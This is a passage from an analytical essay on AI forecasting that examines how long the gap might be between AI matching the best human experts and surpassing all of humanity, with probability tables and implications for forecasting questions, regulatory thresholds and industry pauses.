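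A fast takeoff in AI research doesn't guarantee that the two dates are close together. If the takeoff comes years before AI matches the best managers and negotiators, it happens before the gap between the dates starts. In that case the gap could even be negative, as in the earlier example of an AI workforce with uneven abilities.

A self-sustaining acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.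 If a spurt ended after AI had passed the top expert but before it had passed all of humanity, progress through the rest of the gap would return to the old pace.

### Chips, experiments and training time

Better algorithms may not help without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. The researchers don't claim that AI works this way, but they cite evidence that recent algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. The closer reality is to the formula, the more the time between beating the top expert and beating all of humanity depends on how fast factories can produce chips.

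New chips also need data centers. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The need for experiments also limits the speed of progress, and nobody knows by how much. Second Thoughts describes two possibilities for a superintelligent AI researcher. If progress consists mostly of small steps that each need the results of the one before, the AI might be three times as productive as people, which would shorten the illustrative case's 3.3 years to 13 months. If people routinely overlook breakthroughs that existing data would support, it might be a thousand times as productive. The 3.3 years would then shrink to about a day, and other limits would take over.

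One of those limits is the time it takes to produce a new model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the time to build each generation shrinks towards zero, no matter how large the improvements become. This build time sets a minimum gap for a humanity bar based on the hardest problem. If AI needed three more generations after matching the experts, and each took three months to train and test, the gap would last at least nine months. A total-work bar might need no new generation, only more copies of the existing model.

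Phil Trammell makes a related point in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity "even after R&D is automated".

### Three gaps and thirty years of uncertainty

None of this evidence is enough to determine how long the gap will be, but we can calculate how different gaps would change a forecast. A forecaster in January 2027 might give a 10% chance that AI will pass the expert bar by January 2029, a 50% chance by January 2035 and a 90% chance by January 2059. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 30 years. These numbers are illustrative, but the median is only about a year later than Lifland's after his April 2026 update.

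The table adds a fixed gap of four months, two years or eight years. It assumes waiting times from January 2027 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits all three of the forecaster's dates.

| Gap | Median date for the humanity bar | Chance by the end of 2030 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as the expert bar) | January 2035 | 26% | 58% | 85% |
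| 4 months | May 2035 | 24% | 57% | 84% |
| 2 years | January 2037 | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 8 years | January 2043 | 0% | 10% | 74% |

The argument holds if the gap is four months. The median then moves by four months, and no probability changes by more than three percentage points, which is a smaller difference than most forecasters could justify. Anyone confident that the gap is this short can ignore the choice of bar when estimating a date.

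A two-year gap moves the median by two years, which is noticeable but small beside the 30-year range. Forecasters can revise their own dates by more than that in a year. The Metaculus median for general AI moved two and a half years earlier between October 2025 and October 2026. So someone comparing a 2035 forecast for the expert bar with a 2037 forecast for the humanity bar can't tell whether the difference comes from the definition or from ordinary disagreement.

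An eight-year gap moves the median from 2035 to 2043, so the definition matters on any reasonable view. But the gap is only about a quarter of the 30-year range, and a forecaster who looked just at the overall spread of dates might overlook it.

The table treats the gap as fixed, but it probably depends on when AI passes the expert bar, as takeoff speed does in the AI Futures Project's simulations. The gap is also uncertain. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a related wait ranges from under nine months to almost ten years, and the three cases fall within or close to that range.

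### When the choice decides a question

Forecasting questions usually have deadlines, which make the gap matter more than the median. The difference between the first row of the table and any other row is the chance that AI passes the expert bar before the deadline and the humanity bar after it. The question would then resolve yes under the expert definition and no under the humanity definition.

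For a question that closes at the end of 2030, the choice of bar changes the probability of a yes by 3 percentage points with a four-month gap, 16 with a two-year gap and 26 with an eight-year gap. The two-year gap is small against a 30-year range, but it cuts the probability from 26% to 10%, so a bettor who misread the definition would pay more than twice the fair price. For a question that closes in 2050, the same mistake changes the probability by 2 points. Smith makes a similar point about the distant future in his introduction to Naam's essay, where he says he thinks AI in 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

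The weak version of the argument also becomes less convincing as forecasts become more certain, and many people have recently become surer that AI will pass the expert bar soon. After the METR report, Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that can automate all AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people slowed the work down.

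Suppose a forecaster like this gives the expert bar a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. If AI takes two more years to beat all of humanity, the chance that it does so by the end of 2030 is only 50%. If it takes four more months, the chance is still 87%. So the people who expect AI to match the experts within a few years and who talk most about superintelligence have the most reason to define it carefully, unless they are also confident in a very fast takeoff.

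Once AI passes the expert bar, the only thing left to forecast is how much longer it will take to beat all of humanity. Gaps of four months and eight years will then be very different predictions, even if they looked similar next to a 30-year range of possible dates for passing the expert bar.

### When the choice decides a rule

Governments and companies can also write rules that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability. For these rules, a short gap between the two bars can matter more than a long one if AI is improving fast enough. If AI progress is ten times as fast as today and the bars are four months apart, AI makes more than three years of progress at today's pace between them. A law that took effect when AI outperformed all of humanity would start only four months after one that took effect when AI matched the best expert, but it would first apply to systems that were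 more than three years of ordinary progress ahead.

Regulators would also need time to establish that AI had passed either bar. METR took 11 weeks to assess one cooperating company. If checking the expert bar took as long, almost two thirds of a four-month gap would pass before regulators confirmed it had begun. In an eight-year gap, 11 weeks would hardly matter. Governments could pass a law after AI matched the experts and still have years to prepare for the humanity bar.

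A threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its own models, shows how hard such checks are. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic considers AI progress "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In a filing ahead of its stock market launch, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

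*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, gives METR's broader estimate as about twice the earlier speed, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The threshold lies in the middle of that range, so both readings fit the evidence. This condition concerns acceleration, not the expert or humanity bar, but either bar would be at least as hard to measure because "virtually all cognitive tasks" covers far more than the benchmark scores of one company's models.

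A rule meant to prevent harm during the gap therefore needs to take effect before AI passes the expert bar, especially if takeoff is fast. Chan and colleagues propose measures that don't depend on either bar, such as auditors inside AI companies, regular reports on how much of the research AI does, and a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Regulators could apply a speed limit without agreeing on what counts as superintelligence, because it responds to the pace of progress.

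### Pauses between the two bars

The argument assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down after it matches the experts, which became harder to take for granted in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. After METR's report, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

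A pause before AI passes the expert bar delays both dates and needn't change the gap between them, but a pause between the two dates lengthens the gap by an amount that depends on what stops. Suppose companies stop improving software for a year but can still buy chips and run more copies of their existing AI. In the illustrative case, the workforce has to grow a hundredfold, which takes two years at tenfold annual growth. During the pause it grows only 2.5-fold, from new chips. The remaining 40-fold growth takes another 1.6 years, so the gap lasts 2.6 years, about seven months longer than without the pause. If passing the humanity bar means solving a problem that humanity can't solve, and that takes a better model, the pause adds the full year.

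Restrictions on running AI would lengthen the gap between the two dates. A government might let a company finish an expert-level model but allow only a few copies to run until safety tests were complete. AI would have passed the expert bar, but its total work would remain tiny during the tests.

Limits on the speed of AI progress could lengthen the gap most when it would otherwise be short. If AI progressed at ten times the old pace after passing the expert bar, the 3.3 years of progress in the illustrative case would take four months. If its speed were limited to 1.9 times the old pace, as measured by METR, the same progress would take 21 months.

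A fast takeoff also makes a pause more likely, because sudden progress alarms people. Governments or companies may therefore be most likely to intervene between the two bars in the futures where AI could otherwise get from one to the other fastest. For the forecaster with the 30-year range, a one-year pause would lengthen a four-month gap to 16 months and lower the chance that AI passes the humanity bar by the end of 2030 from 24% to 15%.

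Intervention is far from certain. A company that pauses alone delays only its own systems, and its competitors can still pass the humanity bar if that bar counts all AI together. The dispute over Amodei's proposal shows how difficult a general pause would be, even with support from several leading companies. Forecasters who expect a short gap because software can improve quickly should still state how likely they think a pause is, since a one-year pause would last three times as long as a four-month gap.
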